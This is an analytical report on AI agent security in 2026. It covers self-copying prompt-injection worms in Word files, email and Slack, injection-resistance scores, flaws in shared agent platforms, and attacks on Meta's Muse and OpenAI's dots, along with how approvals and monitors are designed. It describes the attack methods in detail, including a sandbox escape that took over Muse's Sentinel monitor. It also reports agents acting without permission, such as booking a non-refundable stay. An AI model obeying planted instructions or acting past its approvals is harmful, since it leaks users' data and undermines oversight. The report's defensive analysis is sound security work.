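Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can spread hidden instructions from one Word document to another. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reported on a demonstration by the researcher Håkon Måløy. An attacker hides instructions in a Word file as tiny white text on a white background, which Copilot still reads because it ignores size and colour. When someone uses the file as a source for a new document, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then infect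 the next one.

The worm could alter the contents of documents as it spreads. An infected market analysis from the internet might change the figures in a financial report. People who don't know anything is wrong would then use that report to write others and share them with colleagues.

This worm probably spreads more slowly than one that travels by email, because a person has to choose to reuse each document. But company templates and reports stay in use for years, and hidden text survives normal file sharing. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, when there was still no fix, but withheld the text of the attack. Unlike Morris II, his demonstration used a finished commercial product, though Joos gives no success rate for it.

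Radware, a security company, had earlier found a flaw in ChatGPT that could have been used in a similar way. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, an email with hidden commands could make ChatGPT send out private data or use the victim's inbox to spread the attack. Radware said OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

### OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026

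On 25 September 2026 OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" on its alignment research blog. The company had found these injections in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). It used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which searches for prompt injections that work.

An attack normally had one goal, such as making the model delete a file. For these tests, OpenAI also required the injection to make the model repeat it where others could read the text. The tests took place in simulated work environments, many of them connected to services such as email and calendars.

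In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to reply to an email from a personal trainer's office and book the next session. The email contained hidden instructions to answer in Spanish and quote the entire original message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply contained the hidden instructions too.

The Spanish was harmless and showed that the assistant had obeyed. The quotation is more worrying because it looks normal. Email programs routinely include the earlier message below a reply, so a filter that looks for copied text, like the one built for Morris II, would have to distinguish ordinary quoting from an instruction that copies itself.

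Another user asked for a spreadsheet based on data that included a fake system warning. The warning led the model to delete a folder of reports and then write the whole attack into a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a related case in which a false note led an agent to remove a security scan from the script that builds a program. OpenAI also found injections that spread through code comments.

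The most elaborate example used Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model read a series of messages that each seemed relevant to its task but gradually replaced the user's goal with the attacker's. It eventually sent a nonsense word to chosen recipients and reposted the injection.

The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the attacker was based on the same model. The Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5, a full-sized model that had been publicly available, and another copy of GPT-5.5 found the attack. So the weakness was not limited to small or experimental models, although both models were older than GPT-5.6.

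OpenAI had seen no sign of these attacks outside simulated training and testing. Its published examples stop after one assistant has made one copy. A second assistant might have ignored the Spanish reply, so these examples are weaker evidence of a spreading worm than the chains in AgentWorm. OpenAI's examples are better evidence that an automated search can discover self-copying text without a person designing it.

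OpenAI has made self-copying attacks one of GPT-Red's training goals. The company's later models should therefore have been exposed to many such attacks before release, and it expects them to be more resistant.

### Evidence that newer models resist

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains how this training works. An attacking model and several defending models train together. The attacker earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn rewards by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods.

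GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which don't arrive through an outside source such as an email. One type of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against it. It also resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection, covering web browsing and tools for programmers.

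GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI compared it with human attackers on a copy of the scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may score better against GPT-Red than against an attacker with a different style.

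GPT-Red also succeeded outside the simulations, against an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close imitation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the system order another and offer it at the same price, and cancelled a customer's order.

The newest scores are from October 2026, when *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. A worm that travels in emails and files attacks indirectly, so the relevant failure rate is 2.87%.

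*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After about 6,000 emails, nobody had succeeded.

If every email had been an independent attempt of similar quality, zero successes in 6,000 would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Many of the attempts were surely weak or repetitive, so the figure is a better guide to the average attack than to the best one. Willison was surprised by the result and thinks training has made injections much harder. But he advises against relying on that resistance where an attack could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

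The challenge also tested a different kind of failure. Irarrázaval instructed the agent never to reveal passwords, change its own files, run commands from emails or send data to outsiders. A self-copying email might spread without any of these actions if the agent quoted it in a reply, which the instructions did not forbid.

OpenClaw agents with similar rules did much worse in the AgentWorm tests, where 37% of attacks succeeded even with the strictest wording. The attacks were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models, but it suggests that the result depends far more on the model and the route of attack than on the written rules.

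### Working out the threshold

The number of copies that similar assistants must read to bring the reproduction number to 1 depends on how often the injection succeeds and how often a success leads to another copy.

At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, 35 copies would be enough if every success led to a new copy, because 35 × 0.0287 is about 1. If only half did, it would take 70. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with a reported rate of 3.77%, the corresponding numbers are 27 and 54 copies. Most recipients may not have such an assistant, so the last column assumes that 5% do, as in the earlier invented example.

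| Model | Success rate of indirect injections | Copies read, if every success is copied | Copies read, if half are copied | Messages sent, if half are copied and 5% of recipients have a similar assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27 | 54 | About 1,060 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 35 | 70 | About 1,390 |

Maria's assistant could write to 400 clients. If 5% of them had assistants running GPT-6 Sol and half the successes were copied, the reproduction number would be about 0.29, and the message would soon die out. If half the clients had such assistants, it would be about 2.9, even though the model is equally resistant in both cases. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol raised the threshold by less than a third, and a modest increase in the number of people using assistants would cancel that.

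Assuming that half of the successes are copied may underestimate the spread. In the AgentWorm trials, between 85% and 99% of the agents that saved the worm also sent it on, depending on the model. The attackers in those trials had designed the text to spread, as anyone writing a real worm would.

### Why a test rate is not a field probability

The 2.87% is an average over many attacks, but a worm is a single text that its author has chosen because it works. That average could mean that every attack succeeds 2.87% of the time, or that 2.87% of attacks always succeed and the rest always fail. In the second case, an attacker who found one of the successful texts would need only one assistant to read each carrier's message. Real models probably fall between these two cases. An attacker can also test attacks on a copy of the target first, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine.

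Repetition also raises the rate, because a message that stays in a mailbox may enter the model's input many times. With three independent chances, a 2.87% rate becomes 8.4%, and the threshold falls from 35 copies to 12. However, the chances are unlikely to be fully independent. Against Kimi-K2.5, 22% of first attempts succeeded, and the measured rate after three attempts was 40%, compared with the 53% expected if the attempts were independent.

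Other conditions make a real outbreak harder. Mail filters may remove the message before any assistant reads it. Recipients will use different models, and text that works on one may fail on another. Many assistants ask the user to approve an email before sending it. A client who receives an unexpected reply in Spanish may also ask about it.

These factors don't fully cancel out, so the true threshold for a skilled attacker could be far below 35 copies or far above it. The test rate is more useful for comparing models on the same test than for predicting an outbreak. Even those comparisons require some care, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time by one measure and less than 3% of the time on several of OpenAI's other tests.

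The threshold also leaves out how quickly someone can stop the spread. If a worm relied on a weakness in ChatGPT, OpenAI could change the service for everyone at once, much as Google disabled the fake Docs app. Nobody could do that for 40,000 copies of OpenClaw on their owners' computers. Each owner would have to find the worm in the configuration file and delete it, and a cleaned agent could catch it again from one that was still infected.

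## Agent platforms shared by many customers

All of ChatGPT's customers share one service and any flaws in it. Companies that offer assistants under their own names often share a platform and its flaws too. A bank, for example, may rent an agent platform from a company such as Google or Microsoft, add its own instructions and data, and put its name on the resulting chatbot.

### What customers share

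Every customer of an agent platform depends on the same basic code. Agents may also share an execution environment, the system that runs their programs. Connectors, which link an agent to services such as email or Slack, sometimes come from an outside supplier that stores many customers' credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) together. Customers can also create agents from a shared template, and whoever controls the template may keep some control over the agents.

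Two banks can safely run the same code if neither can change it. But neither should be able to access the other's conversations, data or credentials, and permission to edit one agent should not give anyone control over another.

When this isolation fails, the damage depends on which boundary broke. On Google's cloud, a customer groups related agents and data into projects, and one customer can have many. A failure between agents lets someone who controls one agent affect others in the same project. A failure between projects exposes the customer's other projects, and a failure between customers exposes other customers.

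Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers, each customer has four projects, each project has five agents, and each agent talks to 500 people a day. These figures are invented.

| What one attacker can reach | People reached per day |
|---|---|
| One agent | 500 |
| Every agent in the project | 2,500 |
| Every project of the same customer | 10,000 |
| Every customer | 10,000,000 |

### One edit permission in Dialogflow CX

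In July 2026 the security company Varonis described a failure between agents in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots and voice assistants. Companies use the platform for customer support, banking and health care. *Rogue Agent* (Varonis, 2026) explains that developers could add their own Python code to an agent using Code Blocks, for example to check what a user had typed. Google ran this code in an environment that customers could not see or control.

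All the agents that used Code Blocks in a project shared one such environment, and a single file in it prepared every block to run. Varonis found that code from one agent could overwrite this file. The altered version would then run whenever any of those agents used a Code Block.

The attacker needed only permission to update one agent's playbooks (the structured instructions for a conversation). A company might give that permission to a contractor who looks after a single chatbot. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this permission let its holder run code, though it looked like permission to edit content. A stranger on the internet could not have used the flaw, so the realistic attackers were a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

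The altered file could read the whole conversation and make the agent reply with any text the attacker chose. Varonis gave the example of a message asking the user to log in again. Because the attacker was already copying the conversation, they would receive any password the user typed in reply. A Varonis executive said users could also have given away insurance or financial details (Axios, *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026).

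Such a request would have been very hard to recognise as phishing. It would have had no suspicious sender and needed no link, and the user would have started the conversation on the company's own service, where a request to confirm an identity is normal. Varonis did not test how many people would comply. The attacker would have had to wait for users to start conversations, since the altered file ran only during them.

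The attacker's code wrote the reply, so the language model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference.

### How far the flaw reached

Varonis tested in its own Google Cloud environment and showed that control could spread to other agents in the same project, provided they also used Code Blocks. Neither Varonis nor Google has described any effect on another project or customer, so the known reach matches the second row of the table.

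The shared environment had two related weaknesses. It had unrestricted internet access, so an attacker could send data out even if the customer had set up the perimeter that Google sells to prevent this. It also exposed an access token for an account that Google managed. The token was of little use because the account had few privileges, but Varonis warned that an attacker could have gained power inside Google's own project if Google had ever given the account more privileges.

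It is also unclear how long an attacker could have kept control. Google's service starts and stops copies of the environment as traffic changes, and a new copy would normally contain the original file. Varonis calls the altered code persistent but does not report how long it lasted. An attacker might have had to repeat the change, leaving another trace each time.

### The repair and the search for victims

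Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Google made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Varonis and Google both said they knew of no real attack. This is weaker evidence than it would be for most flaws, because Google's logs recorded neither the overwritten file nor the code inside it. An attacker could also restore the original Code Block, which would make the agent's settings look normal while the altered file kept running. However, the edit that began the attack could appear in the audit logs, and a large phishing campaign would probably have led to complaints from users. An attacker who only read conversations would have been much harder to notice.

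Google told Axios that customers did not need to do anything, but Varonis wrote that both companies recommended checking for suspicious playbook updates. Both statements can be true if Google was talking about the repair. A customer that wants to know whether anyone used the flaw before June still has to search its own records.

Dialogflow CX has had similar problems before. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let some developers with rights over one agent gain rights over the project. Google fixed it in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes another flaw, which could have let a user with certain roles take over a whole project by importing a malicious playbook. Google patched it on 15 March 2026, while working on Varonis' report. Companies that use the platform would be wise to treat anyone who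 can edit an agent as a possible administrator of the project.

Boundaries between Google's customers have failed too, though in a different product. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration through Conversational Analytics* reports a flaw in Looker Studio, a tool for making reports. Google did not properly check the details of new agents, so an attacker could create one that drew data from a victim's sources. The flaw broke the most important boundary, the one between customers, but it only exposed data and did not let the attacker speak to the victim's customers.

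### A ChatGPT link that built an agent

Later in July, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) described a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. Employees create these agents by telling a builder, in ordinary language, what they want. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that a link to the real ChatGPT website could contain instructions for the builder. When an employee opened the link, the builder followed them without asking.

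Zenity's link was the same kind used by the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but it created a new agent that followed the attacker's instructions instead of planting a note in an assistant's memory. The builder connected the agent to the employee's existing services, turned off approval requests, published it and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for new instructions.

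The attack worked only if the employee was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. Because of that existing connection, no new permission screen appeared. Zenity Labs, the company's research group, found that even the preview ran the agent on the employee's real accounts.

The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes the tasks Zenity then gave the agent. The agent found a database password in Slack and emailed it to the attacker. It also wrote to colleagues from the employee's Teams account, asking them to confirm a login on a page the attacker controlled. In another test, it produced a request to approve a $242,500 transfer.

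According to Zenity, phishing inside the organisation could create more compromised agents. The attack could therefore spread, but each new compromised agent would require another employee to fall for a phishing message. Zenity published no success rates, so we can't tell whether each compromised agent would lead to more than one other on average.

Zenity said every organisation that used Workspace Agents with connected services was exposed. But each malicious agent had only the access of the employee who clicked, so breaking into one organisation gave no access to another. To enter 100 organisations, an attacker would have had to deceive someone in each.

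OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after Zenity reported it, by removing the part of the web address that carried the instructions. OpenAI was probably much quicker than Google because it could delete one small feature, while Google had to secure an environment that customers' agents were using.

Zenity Labs blamed two design choices. The builder acted on text from a link without confirmation, and the same text could switch off the approval requirement. OpenAI's fix removed the first problem. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder mentions a change to the second. If it remains, an attacker who found another way to send text to the builder could still switch off approvals. A safer design would let only a person change the approval settings, on a screen the model can't operate.

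### Impostor agents in Microsoft's cloud

Organisations that use Microsoft's cloud can give each agent its own identity in Entra, the system that manages their logins and permissions. They create these identities from a template called a blueprint. According to Compass Security (2026), the blueprint holds the credentials and the agents hold the permissions, so someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent made from it.

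Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (November 2026) showed how an impostor could use a blueprint to enter someone else's organisation. The impostor creates the blueprint in their own tenant and sends the victim a link to Microsoft's real approval screen. The Google Docs worm used the same trick with an app. An ordinary employee can approve access only to what they can already reach, while an administrator can approve access for the whole organisation.

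After the approval, the attacker can create agents inside the victim's organisation. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, reports that one approval could lead to as many as 250 agent identities. Extra agents that inherit the same permissions don't give the attacker access to anything new, but they could slow the clean-up. If a service limits how much each identity can send, 250 identities could also send far more than one.

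Proofpoint used its agents to read information about users and groups but did not send messages with them. To send messages, an attacker would need the victim to approve a permission that allows it.

Victims might also struggle to see what they had approved. In Proofpoint's tests, the user permissions that agents inherited did not appear in Entra or in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read such settings. The blueprint also automatically received the right to create agents, which the victim could not revoke separately. Proofpoint recommends restricting who can approve outside blueprints and checking the logs for new agents.

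Proofpoint told Microsoft about the technique before publishing it, and there is no evidence that anyone has used it in a real attack. Antipov notes that Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which could give attackers more openings. The attack Proofpoint demonstrated doesn't depend on this change, because the attacker's blueprint comes from outside. The change would be more useful to someone who had already taken over an employee's account.

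A genuine supplier's blueprint could be more dangerous than an impostor's, because an impostor has to persuade each organisation separately, while a thief who gains control of a popular supplier's blueprint also gains the approvals its customers have already given. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use all the agents made from it, in every tenant. Datadog demonstrated this by taking over a privileged agent through an outside supplier's blueprint. The attack can cross from one customer to another without any software malfunctioning.

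Criminals are already looking for similar credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used an AI tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that OAuth apps use to identify themselves. The attackers' AI agents then acted through the compromised apps inside the organisations that used them. The report concerns ordinary apps, but a blueprint's credentials would be valuable for the same reason.

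Datadog Security Labs advises organisations to limit who can change their blueprints and to review the permissions of agents made from outside blueprints. The review can reduce what a thief can do with the supplier's credentials, but it can't prevent their theft because the customer doesn't hold them.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 attackers stole credentials from Salesloft, a company that makes software for sales teams and offered an AI chat agent called Drift. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep records of their own customers. Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections, and the attackers used the stolen tokens to enter the customers' accounts.

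The Drift incident was data theft, and the published reports do not describe the attackers taking over Drift's conversations or sending messages to anyone. It is relevant here because tokens stolen from one supplier exposed hundreds of organisations that otherwise had little to do with each other.

Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers may not have taken data from all of them, but the theft reached far beyond the single project in Varonis' tests.

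Larsen, Lin and colleagues date the main activity from 8 August to at least 18 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). The attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, including records of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues conclude that these credentials were the main target.

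On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This closed every customer's connection at once, as with the fake Docs app, but the attackers had already been active for at least ten days.

Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google's researchers confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them 19 days earlier, on 9 August, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace, and its researchers told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

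Revoking the tokens did not cancel the other credentials the attackers had found. A password or cloud key that an employee had pasted into a support case still worked after 20 August. Each organisation had to search its own records for such secrets and replace them, and Salesloft could not do that for its customers.

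## Meta Muse and OpenAI dots: checking messages before they are sent

The Drift thieves used their access to take data. A personal agent has similar access to one person's accounts and can also send messages from them. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched one called dots three weeks later. Both companies check at least some of their agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Such a check can stop a harmful message no matter how the attacker gained control, as long as the message has to pass through it.

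### What each agent can read, remember and send

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's cloud, which stores the user's files and the credentials for connected services. Meta supplies connectors for email, cars, home devices, Instagram and Facebook, and Muse can write its own for other services, as Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Muse also keeps past conversations and memories, and it can work in the background.

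According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot also has its own computer and starts with whatever ChatGPT's memory already contains about the user. Fortune reported in December 2026 that dots can send email and make purchases through connected accounts.

Most of these abilities depend on the user's choices. A new Muse or dot can't write to Maria's clients until she connects her email. Dot users also choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Dots became available in eligible large organisations on 18 November unless an administrator opted out, but that doesn't connect anyone's accounts. Muse had at least one broader default, since a Meta employee found that it could read push notifications on Android phones without the user switching this on.

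Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 10 million downloads by November. Neither figure shows how many people use Muse regularly or have connected an account that can send messages, which would be a better measure of its reach. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure for dots.

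### The September flaws and the October leak

On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle published an attack on Muse's Mac app. Malware already running on the Mac could redirect the user's dictation to the attacker, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026). The attacker could then read the dictated words, add instructions that Muse would trust, and copy a login token for the user's Muse account. With the token, Wardle could read the account's chat history and direct Muse on his other devices. He had it report the exact location of his iPhone.

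Wardle's attack involved reading and leaking information. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them on its own. It is unclear whether a safeguard blocked them or the model declined to send them. Wardle published the flaw without first telling Meta, which then released what he called a "fix".

A few days later, The Information reported a separate flaw that could have let an attacker access a user's sensitive personal data. Meta replied that an attack would usually require the user to click through a warning, and it made the warning more prominent, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). The risk was again that an attacker could read and leak data, and there were no reports of messages sent to other people.

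A leak in October required no hijack. Researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared Muse conversations in stored records of DNS lookups, the requests that translate website names into network addresses. *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that some of the conversations were sensitive and that Meta suspended the sharing feature.

### NebuSec's malicious page

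On 20 November the security firm NebuSec published a more serious attack, which began when Muse opened a malicious web page. *ИИ больше нельзя верить* (Antipov, 2026) describes the steps of the attack.

1. The researchers got Muse to export the page as a document. A flaw in Muse's browser let the page run its own code inside the container, the sealed part of the virtual machine where the agent works.
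2. That code sent the user's conversations and memories to an outside server. Meta's monitoring layer, Sentinel, should have stopped it or asked the user, but it had weaknesses in how it classified and checked requests.
3. Flaws in the Linux operating system then let the researchers out of the container and gave them full control of the user's virtual machine, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself.

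The researchers could copy and change the conversations and memories, so an attacker could have planted false notes like those behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. The researchers did not report sending anything to a user's contacts. But someone with the stored credentials might be able to use the connected accounts from another computer, where Sentinel would have no control over what they sent.

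The researchers' attack stayed inside one user's machine and did not reach the server beneath it or any other user. To harm a thousand people this way, an attacker would have to get a thousand agents to open the page. The harm would therefore be much more contained than from a flaw in a shared environment, although a popular page could still reach many agents.

NebuSec reported the flaws to Muse's team and said the team had fixed them all before publication. Meta had neither confirmed the fixes nor commented on the research, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone used the attack against real users.

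### The mishaps Meta's staff reported

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described problems with Muse. One employee was chatting with it about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. Another said it reminded her to reply to her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps.

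With help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reuters confirmed that Muse could read Signal messages. On an Android phone, Muse read them as they appeared in notifications, and on a Mac it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, so it can't stop an agent from reading what a device displays. An agent may therefore be able to read content from apps that aren't on its list of connected apps, and anything it reads could end up in a message it sends.

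It is less clear whether Muse leaked one user's data to another. Some employees received chats that seemed to belong to other people, but Reuters could not establish whether the contents were real. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team suggested they were not. He said built-in prompts pushed Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response, often about money or security. Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said many were hallucinations it had fixed.

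Even invented messages would be a problem, because phishing also tends to use alarming claims about money and security. If Muse often sends such messages by mistake, users have less reason to suspect one that an attacker has planted.

In the posts that Constantin describes, Muse did not message an outsider without permission. It came closest when it offered to write to a seller about a coffee table, in what the employee said was "not my conversation". Another employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the booking was real, it was the kind of outward action that Meta's review should have caught.

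### How the two companies review actions

Meta uses separate models and classifiers to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, including for prompt injections. Sentinel then checks traffic leaving the machine and asks for approval when necessary, according to *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026). Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that Sentinel halts actions including money transfers, purchases and emails.

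Both checks run outside the container, and Sheasha writes that the agent can't override Sentinel. The agent also works without seeing the real credentials, so a hijacked agent should have no password to leak. Meta designed these protections assuming that some attacks would get through. It offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before dots act. Users can add their own preferences through Custom Rules. Maria might, for example, want her dot to answer existing clients on its own but ask before writing to anyone new. A rule like this helps only if the agent can't change it. In the attack Zenity demonstrated on Workspace Agents, the planted text that created the agent also turned off its approval requests.

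A separate model should do the check, because a model that has just followed a planted instruction can't reliably judge whether to carry it out. The second model is less likely to make the same mistake if it receives only the user's request and the proposed action, not the email containing the planted instruction.

NebuSec's attack showed that Meta's check was not fully separate from the agent. Sentinel ran outside the agent's container but on the same virtual machine, so full control of the machine included control of Sentinel. That control would not have extended to a check on a different server. But more of the user's private messages would then have to leave the machine for inspection, and Meta advertises keeping data there as a benefit.

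### What a reviewer needs to know

Entori's *Before You Allow*, a guide for people who connect assistants to their accounts, advises checking the exact tool, recipient, destination and content before approving an action. It also points out that connecting an account and approving an action are separate decisions. Maria may allow her assistant to send email without wanting it to send every email it might write.

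The recipient and content are the easiest to check, but they are often not enough. A friendly note with a link is normal in an accountant's email. The hijacked note was suspicious because Maria had asked only for a summary of her mail, so a reviewer also needs to know what the user requested.

The fourth piece of information is where the instruction came from. If the idea of writing to every contact first appeared in a stranger's email, the reviewer should be suspicious even if the wording is polite. The agent's software can record which text came from the user and which from outside. That record is more reliable than asking the model, since Ye and colleagues found that models judge the source of a passage partly by how it sounds. But the record can be wrong. In Wardle's attack, the added instructions arrived with the user's dictation, so a reviewer would have taken them for a genuine request.

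With these four pieces of information, a reviewer could treat Maria's messages as follows.

| Maria's request | What the assistant tries to send | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a client's question about fees | A reply to that client with the fees | Allow |
| Send the spring newsletter | One text to 400 clients | Ask once, showing the text and the number of recipients |
| Arrange a meeting with a new client | An email to the client with another client's tax file attached | Block |
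| Send a client's accounts to the bank | The accounts, to an address found in a recent email | Ask, showing where the address came from |
| Summarise new mail | A link to 400 clients | Block |

Asking Maria makes sense when she knows something the reviewer doesn't, such as whether the bank uses that address. It makes less sense when nothing in her request could explain the message, because she might approve the attack by mistake.

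### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026), an AI-generated article that quotes Anthropic, says the company reported that users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89%.

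The 13.6% is much stronger evidence of a problem than the 97%, which is not alarming by itself because most requests are harmless and users should approve them. The 13.6% may be too pessimistic for email, since Maria can probably judge a note to her clients more easily than a programmer can judge an unfamiliar command. An independent study would be useful, because Anthropic sells the classifier that did better.

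A review system can reduce fatigue by asking fewer, more specific questions. Maria is more likely to notice an attack if she sees "Send this link to 400 clients?" than "Allow the assistant to use email?" The question also has to appear somewhere the attacker can't answer it. Someone who holds the token for a user's account, as Wardle did, might be able to approve requests that appear in the assistant's own chat.

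Automated checks work only if nothing can approve an action before they run. Since October 2026, add-ons for Claude Code called mods can approve some actions before the classifier checks them. Pipeline Mag reports that a mod can even approve an action that one of the user's own rules forbids, unless an organisation manages the account or settings.

### How many errors to expect

Suppose an agent has 10 million users who each send 10 messages a day through it, or 100 million in total. Suppose also that 100,000 of those messages come from hijacked agents, and that the review flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, although the number of users is close to the number of Muse accounts.

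hijacked messages missed = 100,000 × 5% = 5,000 a day

legitimate messages flagged ≈ 100 million × 0.1% = 100,000 a day

Wrongly stopping 100,000 messages a day would bring the company a lot of complaints, but each user would get a false alarm only about once every 100 days, which is probably too rare to cause approval fatigue.

About half of the flagged messages would be hijacked, since the review would produce 95,000 correct warnings and 100,000 false ones. This share depends on how common attacks are. With only 1,000 hijacked messages a day, the same review would catch 950 and still flag about 100,000 legitimate messages, so about one warning in 106 would be correct. Most days would have no large attack, so users would learn that the warnings were nearly always wrong.

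The outcome also depends on what happens to a flagged message. This comparison again uses 100,000 hijacked messages and assumes that users catch 13.6% of them when asked, the rate in Anthropic's study.

| Response | Hijacked messages sent per day | Questions to users per day | Legitimate messages stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged message | 5,000 | None | About 100,000 |
| Ask about every flagged message | About 87,000 | About 195,000 | Only those that users refuse |
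| Ask about every message, with no automated review | About 86,000 | 100 million | Only those that users refuse |

Asking users only about flagged messages stops almost as many attacks as asking about every message, with about one five-hundredth as many questions. But both are far worse than blocking flagged messages, because users approve most of the attacks the software has already found. If rarer and clearer questions led users to reject 80% of flagged attacks, about 24,000 hijacked messages would get through, which is a big improvement but still nearly five times as many as with blocking. A sensible compromise is to block messages that are very likely to be attacks and ask only about the doubtful ones.

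The 5,000 missed messages could be spread across many agents or concentrated in a few. At 400 messages each, the 100,000 hijacked messages would come from 250 agents like Maria's. If the review judged each message independently, about 20 of every agent's 400 would get through. Pausing an agent after its first flagged message would then stop nearly all of them, because the chance of an agent's first two messages both getting through would be only one in 400.

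But the 400 messages would probably be almost identical, so the review would tend to pass or flag them all. In the extreme case, 12 or 13 agents would send all their messages and the other 237 or so would send none. Pausing agents after a flag wouldn't stop those 12 or 13, because none of their messages would be flagged. A reviewer that looked at recent activity might still detect that one agent was suddenly writing to 400 people, and a cap on volume would limit the damage even if this went undetected.

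An attacker can also look for messages that fall in that 5%. Adults in supported countries can get a dot with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, so an attacker could test different messages on their own account and use one that passed. The 95% detection rate would overstate the protection against that attacker, for the same reason that a model's average resistance to prompt injection is a poor guide to its resistance to the best attack.

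### Messages that look normal

Reviewers are likely to miss a harmful message that fits the user's request. In OpenAI's tests, the self-copying reply to the personal trainer's office had the right recipient, and the user had asked for a reply. To stop it, the reviewer would have to inspect the quoted text as carefully as the new text.

Links are difficult to review because the page behind a link can change after the reviewer checks it and before the recipient opens it. The page can also show the reviewer something harmless, as the scammers' traffic system on X could do. A reviewer that trusted well-known addresses would have let through links to the Google Docs worm's permission screen and to the shared ChatGPT conversation that Huntress investigated. Removing links that the user did not ask for would be safer, though it would sometimes remove a useful one.

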